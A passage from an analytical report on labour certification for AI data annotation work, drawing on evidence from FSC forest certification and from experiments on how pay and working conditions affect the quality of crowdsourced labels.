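The Accord succeeded with problems that are unusually easy to verify. An engineer can photograph a blocked staircase for another engineer to check, and a new fire door normally stays in place after the inspectors leave. The most serious problems in AI data work are usually harder to see. A photograph of a delivery centre will not show that people stayed two hours after their shifts, that a manager dropped someone for joining a union, or that a moderator cannot sleep after months of watching violent videos.

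Digital records can help auditors check working hours. A factory auditor mostly has to rely on the factory's own timesheets, but in data work the lead firm often runs the system in which people complete their tasks, as Microsoft does with UHRS. If the system stores the time of each task, an auditor can compare the lead firm's records with the vendor's payroll, and a vendor would find it much harder to falsify both.

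Task records still leave out many of the hours that workers complain about most. They may not show time spent refreshing an empty task page, attending a compulsory meeting or reading new instructions. They can also make work look continuous when it is not, as when Appen workers moved each other's mice to keep the clock running. Retaliation is even harder to prove, because a vendor can stop sending tasks to someone and blame low demand. To find these problems, auditors need to hear from workers, preferably away from the workplace. A permanent complaints line, like those of the Accord and the Fair Food Program for American farm workers, can let workers report problems that arise between visits.

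The Gujarat reforms could carry over fairly well to pay audits. Lead firms could pay into a common fund, which would assign an auditor to each vendor and pay the auditor a fixed fee. A second organisation could contact a random sample of workers and compare the money in their accounts with the audit report. Given what Short and colleagues found, Fairwork's practice of charging the lead firm is probably better than charging the vendor, but the lead firm also wants a favourable result.

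Repeat checks would be less reliable for distress or bullying than for chimney emissions, because a moderator may tell two interviewers different things depending on how much the moderator trusts each of them. Paying auditors to agree with each other could also encourage them to record only the problems that are easy to confirm.

The threat of lost orders could be very powerful in data work, because a handful of AI developers buy from many vendors. If the largest developers jointly refused to use a vendor that would not fix its contracts or payroll, that vendor would have few other customers. The same threat would discourage vendors from keeping auditors out, as Sama did in 2025. But while a clothing factory often sews for several brands, a data project may have only one client, and everyone on it can lose their work at once if that client leaves. This gives workers a reason to hide problems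 from an auditor, so a scheme would need to protect their pay while the vendor fixes the problems, and to end contracts only as a last resort.

People who work from home are the hardest to audit, because an auditor has to find them through payment records and hope they will talk. If a platform underpays one worker in ten and the auditor interviews 20 workers at random, the chance of reaching at least one who is underpaid is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But if only one in four underpaid workers will say so, the chance of hearing about the underpayment falls to 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The auditor would then need about 83 interviews to raise it back to 88%.

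Interviews still depend on an honest list of workers. A platform that supplies the list can leave out accounts it has suspended or underpaid, and then no number of interviews will uncover the problem. An auditor could guard against this by drawing the sample from the lead firm's task records, which should include everyone who completed a task, whether or not the platform paid them for it.

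## Do certificates change producers or reward those already compliant? Evidence from forests

Certified producers often treat their workers better than uncertified ones do, but they may have done so before they were certified. Forest researchers are unusually well placed to check for earlier differences between producers, because satellites photographed forests for years before certification, whether or not the owners later applied for a label.

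### How forest certification works

In 1992, governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a treaty to stop tropical deforestation. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) began the following year as a voluntary alternative. Its members, who include environmental groups, unions, indigenous peoples' organisations and timber companies, vote in three chambers (environmental, social and economic), each with a third of the votes. Each chamber's votes are split equally between members from richer countries and those from poorer ones. Timber companies therefore cannot outvote everyone else by joining in large numbers.

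*Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) describes how the scheme works. Its standard has ten principles, which cover workers' rights as well as wildlife and logging methods, and the 2012 version includes a criterion on living wages. Independent certifying firms, which the forest companies usually pay, audit each forest before granting a certificate. The certificate lasts five years, with an inspection every year.

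A forest-management certificate covers how a company manages a particular area of forest. A chain-of-custody certificate covers the sawmills, paper makers and traders that handle the wood after harvest, and shows that they can keep track of which wood is certified. A furniture maker can hold a chain-of-custody certificate without managing any forest. FSC's "controlled wood" rules let manufacturers mix certified wood with some uncertified wood, so a product with an FSC label may come only partly from certified forests.

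### How certified sites can look better when nothing has changed

Selection is the tendency of certified producers to differ from others before certification. In an invented example, a country has 100 logging sites. At the 40 well-run sites, 90% of workers have health insurance, compared with 30% at the 60 badly run ones. Well-run sites can pass an audit cheaply, so 18 of them get certified but only two badly run sites do, and no site changes anything in the process.

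| | Well-run sites | Badly run sites | Average share of workers insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 18 | 2 | 84% |
| Uncertified | 22 | 58 | 46.5% |

The average across all 100 sites is still 54%, the same as before, even though the certified sites are 37.5 percentage points ahead and could truthfully advertise that lead.

Researchers have two main ways to remove this error. The first, matching, compares each certified site with an uncertified one that looked similar before certification. In the example, matching would compare the well-run certified sites with well-run uncertified ones, and the gap would disappear. But researchers can match sites only on what they can observe, such as size or distance from a city, and they rarely have a measure of how much a manager cares about workers.

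The second method, like the study of Costa Rican coffee mills, compares the change over time at each certified site with the change at uncertified sites. If a new law raised insurance coverage by five points everywhere, certified sites would go from 84% to 89% and the others from 46.5% to 51.5%, so the estimated effect of certification would be zero. The method removes the influence of differences between sites that don't change over time, including a manager's attitudes. But if a new owner arrives, insures everyone and applies for a certificate in the same year, the improvement the owner made would be wrongly counted as an effect of certification.

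### Forest loss in Mexico

Early certification campaigns in Mexico concentrated on forests that were already well managed. Blackman and colleagues studied 64 forest properties that held an FSC certificate at some point and 2,946 that never did. The certified properties averaged about 19,200 hectares, compared with 3,200 for the others. Communities owned 94% of the certified properties and 39% of the rest. The certified properties also tended to be farther from cities, and there is usually less pressure to clear land in remote areas.

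The researchers combined both methods, using satellite images from 2001 to 2012. They found no detectable effect on deforestation nationally, in separate regions, or in individual years before and after certification. The published version, *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018), reached the same conclusion.

Certification may still have had an effect. The forests were losing only about 0.1% of their area a year, which left little to prevent. Given its margin of error, the matched comparison is consistent with anything from roughly a quarter less clearing to about 80% more. Satellite images of forest loss also miss damage that leaves most of the trees standing.

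Auditors' demands are also evidence of what certification changed. FSC audits produce lists of required corrections, much like Fairwork's action plans for data vendors. Blackman and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,000 demands at 35 Mexican operations, which found that most concerned minor procedures. But another analysis, of 129 operations in 21 countries, found that most demands required real changes in practice. Demands show how far a company was from the standard when it applied, so they are useful evidence of whether certification selects companies that already comply, though a company can meet a demand only on paper.

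### Villages in Indonesia

Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) reported more favourable results in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*. They studied Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, where four concessions (areas a company has long-term rights to log) received certificates between 2005 and 2007. They compared 67 villages in or overlapping these concessions with 33 similar villages in uncertified ones.

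By 2008, forest cover in the certified villages was about five percentage points higher than expected from the comparison, though this result was statistically significant only at a loose threshold. Gaps inside the forest, probably from selective logging, had grown by about four square kilometres more per village. Villages in certified areas were 33 percentage points less likely to depend on firewood and 32 points less likely to report acute respiratory infections. Certification had no clear effect on street lights or the number of health centres.

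The 67 villages belong to only four concessions, so one unusually good company could account for much of the result.

Another problem with the formula for forest cover is that it compares periods of different lengths. It takes the forest lost in the six years from 2000 to 2006, subtracts the loss in the two years from 2006 to 2008, and compares the results for certified and uncertified villages. If certified villages lost two points of forest a year throughout and the others lost one, the result would be 12 − 4 = 8 for certified villages and 6 − 2 = 4 for the others. Certification would appear to have saved four points of forest even though it had changed nothing. Matching makes such a difference in trends less likely but cannot rule it out, so the five-point gain is weak evidence that certification protected these forests.

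### Management plans and mammals in the Congo Basin

Most countries in the Congo Basin require logging companies to have a forest-management plan, which divides a concession into areas and schedules when to log each one. *Do Forest-Management Plans and FSC Certification Help Avoid Deforestation* (Tritsch, Le Velly and colleagues, 2019) compared concessions in Cameroon, Gabon, the Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic. Between 2000 and 2010, deforestation was 74% lower in concessions with an approved plan than in similar ones without. Companies with plans seem to have moved on after logging an area and closed the old roads, which kept out illegal loggers and farmers.

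The 74% is the effect of a legally required plan, not of FSC certification. FSC concessions must also have an approved plan, so a comparison of certified concessions with all others could easily credit certification with the plan's effect. The same problem would arise in data work if a certified vendor operated where labour inspectors were stricter. The benefit of plans is also disputed, because an earlier study that Tritsch and colleagues discuss found more deforestation in six Congolese concessions that had them.

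A review of research on Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certification finds a real reduction in deforestation in Chile, effects of less than 0.1% in Cameroon and Peru, and none in Mexico. Overall, the evidence that certification reduces forest loss is thin.

The evidence on wildlife is stronger. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues, 2024) used camera traps in seven certified and seven uncertified concessions in Gabon and the Republic of the Congo. FSC UK reports that certified concessions had 2.7 times as many mammals over 100 kg, such as gorillas and forest elephants, and 2.5 times as many between 30 and 100 kg.

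Logging roads let hunters into the forest. FSC requires companies to control hunting and close roads they no longer need, so certification could plausibly produce this result. But the cameras recorded the animals only after certification, and some of these forests may have had more elephants before it. Zwerts and colleagues received some of their funding from the conservation group WWF, which supports FSC, and from a programme that promotes certified logging. That is a reason for researchers with other funding to repeat the study, though it does not make the animal counts wrong.

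### Loggers in the Congo Basin

The forest research closest to data work is about the people who cut and saw the timber. *Social impacts of the Forest Stewardship Council certification in the Congo basin* (Cerutti, Lescuyer and colleagues, 2017) pairs nine certified concessions with nine uncertified ones in Cameroon, Gabon and the Republic of the Congo. The paired concessions sold similar timber to similar markets and had similar local jobs and communities. Two companies refused to take part, so the comparison of working conditions covers eight of each.

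The research teams visited in 2013. They interviewed 53 workers and 14 managers, without company representatives present during interviews, and checked the answers in informal conversations. The table shows a selection of their results, as a share of concessions unless stated otherwise:

| Condition | Certified | Uncertified | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and life insurance for all staff | 100% | 25% | Yes |
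| Procedures for dealing with injuries | 88% | 12% | Yes |
| Local medical facilities | 100% | 38% | Yes |
| Checks that workers use their safety gear | 90% | 25% | Yes |
| Active union or other staff association | 100% | 25% | Yes |
| Staff with permanent contracts (share of staff) | 87% | 72% | No |
| Pay range above the national collective agreement | 57% | 25% | No |
| Written rules for resolving conflicts with staff | 25% | 0% | No |

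Many of these differences would matter a great deal to workers. Most uncertified companies also handed out safety gear, but few checked that people wore it. At certified concessions, a staff member checked every day and could keep anyone without the right equipment out of the sawmill.

*Social impacts of the Forest Stewardship Council certification* (Cerutti, Lescuyer and colleagues, 2014), the longer report on the same fieldwork, describes what workers expected after an accident. Workers at certified sites could explain the evacuation procedure and said that a mobile infirmary followed the logging crews. One answer from an uncertified site was that there would surely be a camp nearby with something to treat the injury. Uncertified companies that did not insure all their workers typically covered about 64% of them and dealt with the rest case by case.

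Certified companies also provided better housing. All had showers and toilets in the homes at their workers' compounds, compared with 46% of uncertified companies. But the housing was for permanent staff, and seasonal workers from nearby villages got at most transport or a transport allowance. Annotators on short contracts could also miss out if a standard rewarded benefits that only permanent employees receive.

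The difference in pay was among the least certain. The figures of 57% and 25% are consistent with four companies out of seven and two out of eight, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But a study this small can detect only very large differences, so it doesn't show that pay was the same. Workers in both groups complained less about their basic salary than about the lack of raises and promotions. As in coffee and in Fairwork's assessments of data vendors, certification is much more clearly associated with better conditions than with better pay.

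The law already required much of what the certified companies did better, including providing insurance and proper contracts. Some workers at uncertified sites knew that their employer was breaking the law but had no practical way to enforce it. A certificate that only repeats legal requirements can therefore be useful where there are few inspectors. This is relevant to data vendors in countries with reasonable labour laws but weak enforcement, though such a certificate helps only workers covered by those laws, and many freelancers are not.

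### Did certification cause the better conditions?

Selection could explain at least part of the gap between these concessions. A company with a competent personnel department would find it easier both to insure its staff and to pass an audit. Several uncertified companies could not supply basic staff records, which would have made certification difficult. Cerutti and colleagues say their design cannot establish cause and effect.

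They nevertheless think certification probably made a difference, and their reasons deserve some weight. Most of the certified companies had no reputation for good social or legal conduct in the 1990s. Workers said that services such as the company shop had improved since certification, while staff at uncertified sites reported no particular improvement in recent years. Certification also gave companies a timetable for changes, and auditors came back each year to check progress. But none of this was measured before certification, and people may misremember when something improved. WWF also helped fund the study.

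Some uncertified companies that intended to apply for a certificate already had better conditions than the rest, which fits both explanations. They may have been improving in order to pass, in which case certification had an effect before it was granted, or they may have been better from the start. Only records from several years before they applied could show which is true. Romero, Sills and colleagues wrote that after more than 20 years, FSC certification in the tropics still needed a stringent evaluation that ruled out such rival explanations.

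Looking only at the certified sites would be misleading, because few concessions were certified. At the time of the fieldwork, 24 of the 220 logging concessions in the three countries (about 11%) had an FSC certificate. In the Republic of the Congo, 87% of concessions lacked an approved management plan, as did 69% in Gabon and 35% in Cameroon. Cerutti and colleagues included only uncertified concessions with at least a draft plan, so they probably left out some of the worst employers.

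Certification also had drawbacks for people who did not work for the companies. Certified companies enforced hunting restrictions more strictly, and 83% of the villages near them saw the concession as a constraint on hunting, compared with 50% near uncertified ones. But certified companies were more likely to compensate villagers for damage and to share money with them. Data from four of these companies suggest an average of 56 euros per person a year, about 16% of a typical rural income in Cameroon.

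### Competition from industry labels

Many forest owners and timber companies disliked FSC's rules and the influence it gave environmental groups, so they created their own labels. The American Forest & Paper Association founded the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in 1994, and European forest owners launched what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) in 1999. PEFC recognises national schemes, including SFI, instead of applying one detailed standard everywhere. It now covers much more forest than FSC, and many forests hold both certificates.

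Competition raised the weaker standards in some ways. SFI began as an industry code under which companies reported on themselves. It later added independent audits and separated from the trade association in 2007. PEFC strengthened its requirements on workers' and indigenous peoples' rights in 2010. The industry schemes would have had less reason to make these changes without a more demanding rival and the campaigners who supported it.

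FSC also began to allow labels on products that mixed certified and other wood, partly because manufacturers could not get enough fully certified material. This let far more companies take part, but it made the label harder to interpret.

The standards still differ on rules that cost companies money. SFI allows clear-cuts, areas where loggers remove nearly all the trees, to average up to 120 acres. FSC's rules for the US Pacific coast limit the average to 40 acres. Competition seems to have improved the industry labels without making them equal to FSC's.

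But stricter wording does not always produce better results. A study of Swedish forests cited by Blackman and colleagues found that neither FSC nor PEFC certification improved compliance with the rules for areas of high conservation value. In a survey they also cite, managers in the United States and Canada said FSC and SFI had both led to substantial changes. Managers have an interest in saying so, but their answers suggest even an industry label can have some effect.

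### Illegal timber in Romania and Greenpeace's departure

A company that loses one label may be able to keep another. In 2015 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, released undercover footage that appeared to show managers at Holzindustrie Schweighofer willing to accept wood cut beyond the legal limit. The Austrian company was a major buyer of Romanian timber and held FSC certificates at the time. It denied knowingly buying illegal timber.

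WWF filed a complaint with FSC, and an expert panel recommended cutting ties with Schweighofer. FSC put the company on probation in December 2016 and cut ties in February 2017, nearly two years after the footage appeared. Schweighofer kept its PEFC certification, so it could still offer customers certified wood. The company introduced a public system for tracking its timber trucks by GPS. The scandal and the loss of the FSC label may therefore have changed its behaviour, even though keeping the PEFC label reduced the penalty.

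Greenpeace International, one of FSC's early members, left in 2018. It argued that FSC applied its standard unevenly and could not reliably protect forests in countries with weak government. Several national Greenpeace offices and WWF stayed, and FSC kept its three chambers. Greenpeace did not recommend PEFC as a replacement. In 2021 it published a broader criticism of certification, arguing that governments needed to regulate companies directly.

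Greenpeace made its criticism more visible by leaving, but it gave up its vote on the standard. Companies could keep using the label, and most shoppers probably never heard about the dispute. A union that withdrew from a data-labour scheme might face the same problem, unless the rules required worker representatives for certification to continue.

### Which data vendors would apply?

The first data vendors to seek certification will probably be those with contracts, payroll records and a reputation to protect. Sama and Humans in the Loop, for example, already marketed themselves as ethical employers when Fairwork assessed them. A later comparison of certified and uncertified vendors could therefore show a large gap in working conditions even if certification had changed nothing.

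The worst vendors may never apply for certification. A company that depends on unpaid waiting time would have to change its whole pricing to pass, while a well-run rival might need only a few new policies. As long as some buyers accept uncertified work, the first company can keep selling to them.

Certifying a vendor that already met the standard can help workers if the certificate brings it more orders. Suppose a certified vendor pays $3 an hour and an uncertified one pays $2. If a buyer moves 10,000 hours of work to the certified vendor, workers as a group earn $10,000 more, although neither company has changed its wages. But the workers who gain may not be the ones who lost the work, and total pay rises only if the buyer moves the work. Cerutti and colleagues noted that certified timber companies had received few price premiums while competing with neighbours that spent much less on social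 conditions.

Fairwork's scheme lets the lead firm choose the project, so the firm could put forward the one with its best vendor. Even a project large enough to meet Fairwork's scope rules could be unrepresentative of the firm's supply chain.

Companies can also choose the easiest label. A vendor that fails a demanding assessment could display a general business certificate, like Sama's B Corp mark, or help found an industry label with less strict rules. If buyers ask only whether a vendor is "certified", any of these labels will satisfy them. A contract that names the required conditions, such as paid waiting time, would make it harder to substitute a weaker label.

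A certification label for datasets would need its own chain of custody. A developer may combine annotations from a certified centre in Nairobi with others from an open platform, and a second company may then correct both. If 700,000 annotations in a dataset come from certified work and 300,000 from elsewhere, "made with certified labour" is true but leaves out the workers who produced the other 30%. Recording which vendor produced each annotation would be easier than tracking logs through a sawmill, provided vendors also disclosed their subcontractors.

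## Would better pay and conditions produce better training data?

If certified work came with better data, AI developers would have a selfish reason to buy it. Fairwork makes this argument on its certification site, claiming that fair pay and secure work produce a more "stable, skilled and reliable data workforce". It cites no experiment, and its claim is about the workers, not the labels they produce. But researchers have been testing how pay affects online workers since the late 2000s, and their results are relevant to each part of Fairwork's claim.

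### Accuracy and judgement

For a task with a known answer, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle, data quality means accuracy, the share of labels that match the truth. For a task of judgement, such as deciding how offensive a slur is, two careful people can disagree without either making a mistake. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) cites research that found large differences between countries in how people label hate speech in English. If six out of ten people call a post hateful, recording that proportion describes the post better than labelling it "hateful", and a developer can train a model on the proportion.

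Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They trace bad labels to five causes:

- error, when an annotator does not follow the instructions;
- ambiguity, when the instructions are unclear;
- impossibility, when the item doesn't contain enough information;
- subjectivity, when the answer depends on personal values;
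- identity, when the wrong kind of annotator answers, such as a chatbot in a study of human preferences.

Better pay could plausibly reduce errors, but not those caused by blurred photographs. It helps with unclear instructions only if someone uses the money to rewrite them.

### How buyers check labels

Many buyers mix test items, for which they already know the answer, into the work. In a project described in *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), workers began with a page of ten test items, and one item in ten on later pages was also a test. Of the 711 people who started, 555 (78%) passed the first test and the quality checks. Test items work only if they resemble the rest of the data. Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees warned that unrepresentative test items will keep missing the same problems.

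When nobody knows the right answer, buyers often give the same item to several people and measure how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead if one label is very common. Two moderators who each marked 90% of posts "harmless" at random would still agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

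If the moderators agreed on 85% of posts, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. But even a kappa of 1 shows only that people are consistent. If the guidelines wrongly classify a harmless word as abuse, annotators can all agree on the wrong label.

Expert review can catch that kind of mistake, but it is time-consuming. *MRMR* (2025) describes a set of expert-level questions for testing search systems. Annotators needed about ten minutes for each question and reviewers another four, so reviewing every question added 40% to the working time.

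A cheaper check is to ask the same person the same question again later. Someone who gives the same answer twice but disagrees with colleagues probably holds a different view, while someone whose answers keep changing may be guessing. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported such a check.

Workers can lose pay when managers misjudge why annotators disagree. Harvey and colleagues describe research by Zhang and others on managers who blamed annotators for low agreement and refused to pay large numbers of them. Widespread disagreement more often means that the task is unclear or impossible, which withholding pay does not fix.

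### Six routes from working conditions to better labels

Better conditions could improve data in several ways, and Fairwork's standard covers some of them much more directly than others:

| Route | How it could improve labels | What in Fairwork's standard affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Attracting skilled people | People with other options apply | Minimum and living wage |
| Effort | Workers check more carefully | Pay, but only indirectly |
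| Lower turnover | Experienced workers stay | Secure work, paid leave |
| Time per task | Workers rush less | Pay for all working time, but not task time limits |
| Clear instructions | Workers apply the right rule | Nothing directly |
| Freedom to report bad guidelines | Someone corrects the rule | Due process, appeals, a collective voice |

The Partnership on AI's voluntary guidelines deal more directly with instructions and task times.

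A labour standard may improve data most through the last route. An annotator who sees that a guideline is wrong has little reason to mention it if complaining could lead to a suspension. Test items may not reveal the problem either, because the buyer may have used the same guideline to write the answers. This argument is plausible, but none of the experiments below tested it.

*CrossNews-UA* (2025), a project that compared news articles in several languages, gives an example of a fairer process. Annotators earned 26 cents for each accepted answer and could appeal against rejections. If the majority vote went against them but they had left a valid comment, they still earned 15 cents. This partial payment rewarded them for explaining why they disagreed, and their comments could show project managers where the instructions were unclear.

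### Experiments on pay and accuracy

The best-known early result came from Mason and Watts, who varied pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2009. Workers who were paid more per task completed more tasks, but no more accurately. They also thought their work was worth more, so they may have felt no more generously treated than the others.

Ho, Suri and colleagues got a different result in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015). They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. Everyone accepted the job for 50 cents. Some were then told they would get an extra dollar whatever they did, and others were told they would get it if they found at least 75% of the mistakes other workers had found. Workers in both groups found about 1.3 more mistakes on average than those who received only the 50 cents. The conditional bonus cost the buyer less,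 averaging 97 cents a worker in total pay instead of $1.50.

Ho and colleagues think pay mattered here because workers did not know how many mistakes they had to find to avoid rejection, so a higher payment gave them more to lose. Workers who were told in advance that finding one mistake would guarantee their pay found 1.5 fewer mistakes on ordinary pay, and 1.3 fewer with the unconditional extra dollar. Additional instructions in the Mason and Watts experiment may have removed workers' uncertainty about how to avoid rejection.

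This finding is awkward for labour standards such as Fairwork's platform ratings, which require payment for all completed work, because a guarantee of payment could make some workers less careful. But the guarantee made no significant difference among workers who could also earn the conditional bonus. A vendor can therefore promise everyone their basic pay and reward careful work with a separate bonus.

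The effect of money also depended on the task. Higher pay helped people spot differences between pairs of pictures, and a conditional bonus helped more. A bonus made little difference to transcribing handwriting, where workers already got 95% of the words right. It made no measurable difference to transcribing speakers with heavy accents, although workers got only 75% of the words right. They probably couldn't understand the rest, however hard they listened.

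Ho and colleagues suggest predicting whether a bonus will help by running a small pilot to see whether people who take longer do better work. Each extra minute spent proofreading was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, but people who took longer on transcription were no more accurate.

A newer experiment points to the same limit. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. Everyone was paid £1.95, and half could earn a 75p bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus did not improve accuracy. This may be because it was small and most people had little chance of winning it, but the mistakes suggest that many annotators also didn't know the reporting rules well enough. They caught 82% of the suggestions with spelling errors such as mixed-up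 digits but only 31% of those that broke the rules, so training would probably have helped more than money.

Several other experiments compared pay levels, with mixed results:

- Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015), in *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality*, compared workers in the United States and India. They found that higher pay did improve the data from Indian workers when it was set around India's minimum wage. Earlier experiments had mostly paid less than the minimum.
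- *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, a review, reports that several studies found no effect of pay on accuracy. It also cites Litman and colleagues for the finding that pay does not generally affect internal consistency, which measures whether someone's answers to related survey questions fit together.
- Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, found that both the amount of pay and the way it was structured had substantial effects on workers' effort and attention.

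These studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measured different things. For example, a person can answer a survey consistently without reading it closely. Overall, the evidence on effort suggests a modest benefit on tasks where trying harder helps, and little or none on other tasks.

The experiments also do not test much of what a living wage might do. The tasks run by Ho and colleagues took under nine minutes on average, and an extra dollar for that time does not let anyone give up a second job or sleep better. In most of the experiments, the researchers also assigned people to pay rates at random, which is the right way to measure effort but hides any effect on who applies. In *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments*, Andersen and Lau separate these two effects, since a higher rate may attract different workers as well as change how attentive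 they are.

### Pay and turnover

The evidence that higher pay retains workers is clearer. Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021), in *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, hired 359 Mechanical Turk workers for a half-hour set of questionnaires and invited them back several weeks later, varying the pay for both rounds. In the worst-paid group, which was offered 50 cents each time, 18% returned, compared with 70% in the best-paid group, which was offered $2 and then $8.

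Auer and colleagues concluded that pay had no substantial effect on performance. Their data leave some doubt, because people who earned $2 in the first round gave somewhat more consistent answers across the two rounds. But they could measure consistency only for people who came back, so the difference may reflect who returned rather than how hard they tried.

Keeping experienced annotators can save a vendor enough to pay for a raise. Suppose new annotators earn $3 an hour and need 20 paid hours of training. If they leave after 100 hours, the vendor has paid $300 for 80 useful hours, or $3.75 per useful hour. If they stay for 400 hours, the vendor could pay them $3.56 an hour, almost 19% more, and still spend $3.75 per useful hour. The labels might also improve, since James reports that training and practice make new annotators more consistent.

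This supports the "stable" part of Fairwork's claim, although returning for one more questionnaire is very different from staying in a job. At a staffed site, the vendor also controls much of the turnover. Sama could lose trained annotators because of its short contracts and unpaid gaps between projects, whatever their hourly wage, so a clause on secure work may improve its data more than a small pay rise would.

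### Time pressure and chatbots

A flat rate per item rewards speed. At 10 cents an item, an annotator who completes 40 items an hour earns $4 and one who completes 20 earns $2, even if the slower one makes half as many mistakes. James cites evidence that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may increase agreement, since people in a hurry can all take the same shortcut. A buyer who measured only agreement could wrongly conclude that the deadline had improved the data.

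Workers describe the same problem. "If the hit [task] is underpaid, they will probably rush through," one wrote in a survey reported in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers*. In *How to Minimize Dropout Rate on Mechanical Turk*, Litman looked at 30 Mechanical Turk studies and found that low pay went with more people abandoning the task and less time per question. Litman wrote this for CloudResearch, which sells services to researchers who recruit online. In the emissions experiment, the total time people took barely correlated with their accuracy, so slowing down does not always help.

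Workers doing feedback labour may find that the quickest way to write an answer is to ask a chatbot for it. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed some that seemed to come from a chatbot. The share of workers who do this is harder to establish. The paper cites one estimate of 30–40% for writing tasks, and a study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using chatbots for open-ended questions.

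Researchers mostly identified chatbot answers by their style or by how fast they arrived, but neither is proof. Of the 44 researchers who noticed such answers, 17 rejected the work and seven withheld payment, so an honest worker who writes fluently could lose money. A right of appeal would protect that worker, but it would not help the buyer tell human answers from chatbot answers.

Better pay might reduce chatbot use because workers would have less need to rush, but well-paid workers can also use chatbots to save effort. Some projects combine fairer terms with direct controls on chatbot use. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgements on chatbot answers, the vendors Scale AI and Translated both took measures to stop annotators using language models. Translated also limited new sign-ups and matched people with jobs, which reduces unpaid time spent searching for work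 and could stop longer waits between jobs from cancelling out a pay rise. The project did not compare its labels with others produced on worse terms.

### Three cheap labels or one skilled worker

Buyers can also improve accuracy by collecting several labels for each item and taking the majority. Suppose there are two possible labels, and three workers each choose the right one 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

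0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

One worker who is right 90% of the time gives the buyer slightly better labels, so the buyer could pay that worker about three times as much per label without spending more. If that worker takes twice as long per label, the hourly wage could be only about 1.5 times as high.

The example shows what accuracy is worth, but it doesn't show that a raise will improve it. When Ho and colleagues tripled everyone's pay from 50 cents to $1.50, workers found on average 1.3 more of the 20 spelling mistakes, a gain of 6.5 percentage points. Three workers at 50 cents each would very likely have found more mistakes between them than one worker at $1.50. Paying more makes most sense when it attracts more skilled workers or keeps experienced ones from leaving.

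Voting becomes much less useful when workers make the same mistakes. *Minority Reports* (2025), an analysis of image annotation, notes that objects can be hard to identify when they are distant, blurred or partly hidden. To see the effect, suppose that workers are right 95% of the time on easy items, which make up 70% of the data, and only 45% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 80%, but the majority vote now gains very little:

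| Three workers who are each 80% accurate | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| Their mistakes are independent | 89.6% |
| Each has a one-in-three chance of copying the same chatbot, also 80% accurate | About 87% |
| 30% of items are hard for everyone | About 82% |
| They always make the same mistakes | 80% |

When some items are hard, adding many more voters lowers accuracy towards 70%, because the majority vote of a large group is right on nearly every easy item and wrong on nearly every hard one. The emissions experiment shows this can happen with real tasks. If only 31% of people can recognise a certain kind of error, a vote among three of them will catch it about 23% of the time, so one worker who understands the rules is more useful than any number who don't.

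Paying workers according to the majority vote penalises this kind of skill. On the hard items in the example, a worker who answers correctly has a 30% chance of being outvoted by two colleagues who are wrong.

With several cheap labels per item instead of one, the buyer can see where workers disagree and check those items. If their mistakes are independent, all three workers agree on 52% of items, and about 98% of those labels are correct. The buyer can send the other 48% to an expert. But if the three workers share a misunderstanding, they will agree on the wrong answer, and the buyer won't send that item to the expert.

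Poor working conditions might cause data workers to make the same mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress could change which chatbot answers people prefer. If a whole team works under the same strain, their preferences might shift in the same direction, and a vote among them would not remove the bias. If confirmed, this would be a strong argument for better conditions, but it is still a hypothesis. Most public evidence of psychological strain among data workers comes from content moderation, not from rating chatbot answers.

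### What expert pay shows

Some brokers offer lawyers or programmers up to $150 an hour for feedback, which shows that AI developers will pay a great deal for data that requires scarce skills. A lawyer can spot mistakes in a contract that most people would miss, and developers have to match the high income lawyers can earn elsewhere.

Expert pay follows what the experts could earn elsewhere more closely than it follows the difficulty of the work. The annotators of *MRMR* earned about $7 an hour, adjusted by around 10% for quality, for work that included checking the answers to expert-level questions in their own academic subjects. That was competitive with what teaching assistants earned at their universities. A buyer could not judge the quality of their labels from the hourly rate alone.

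Specialist skills may add little to routine annotation. James reports that legal texts often need specialists, but the combined labels of non-experts can be highly reliable for tasks such as marking names in a text. Paying $150 an hour to label street signs would attract many new applicants, but few of them could do the job noticeably better than the current workers.

A developer that wants skilled annotators can test applicants and pay the best ones more, without any certificate. None of Fairwork's ten thresholds measures whether workers are good at the task. The buyer's interests may also conflict with those of the current workers. If a certified vendor raises wages and then hires more qualified applicants, the data could improve while the workers the scheme was meant to help lose their jobs.

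### Testing certified data directly

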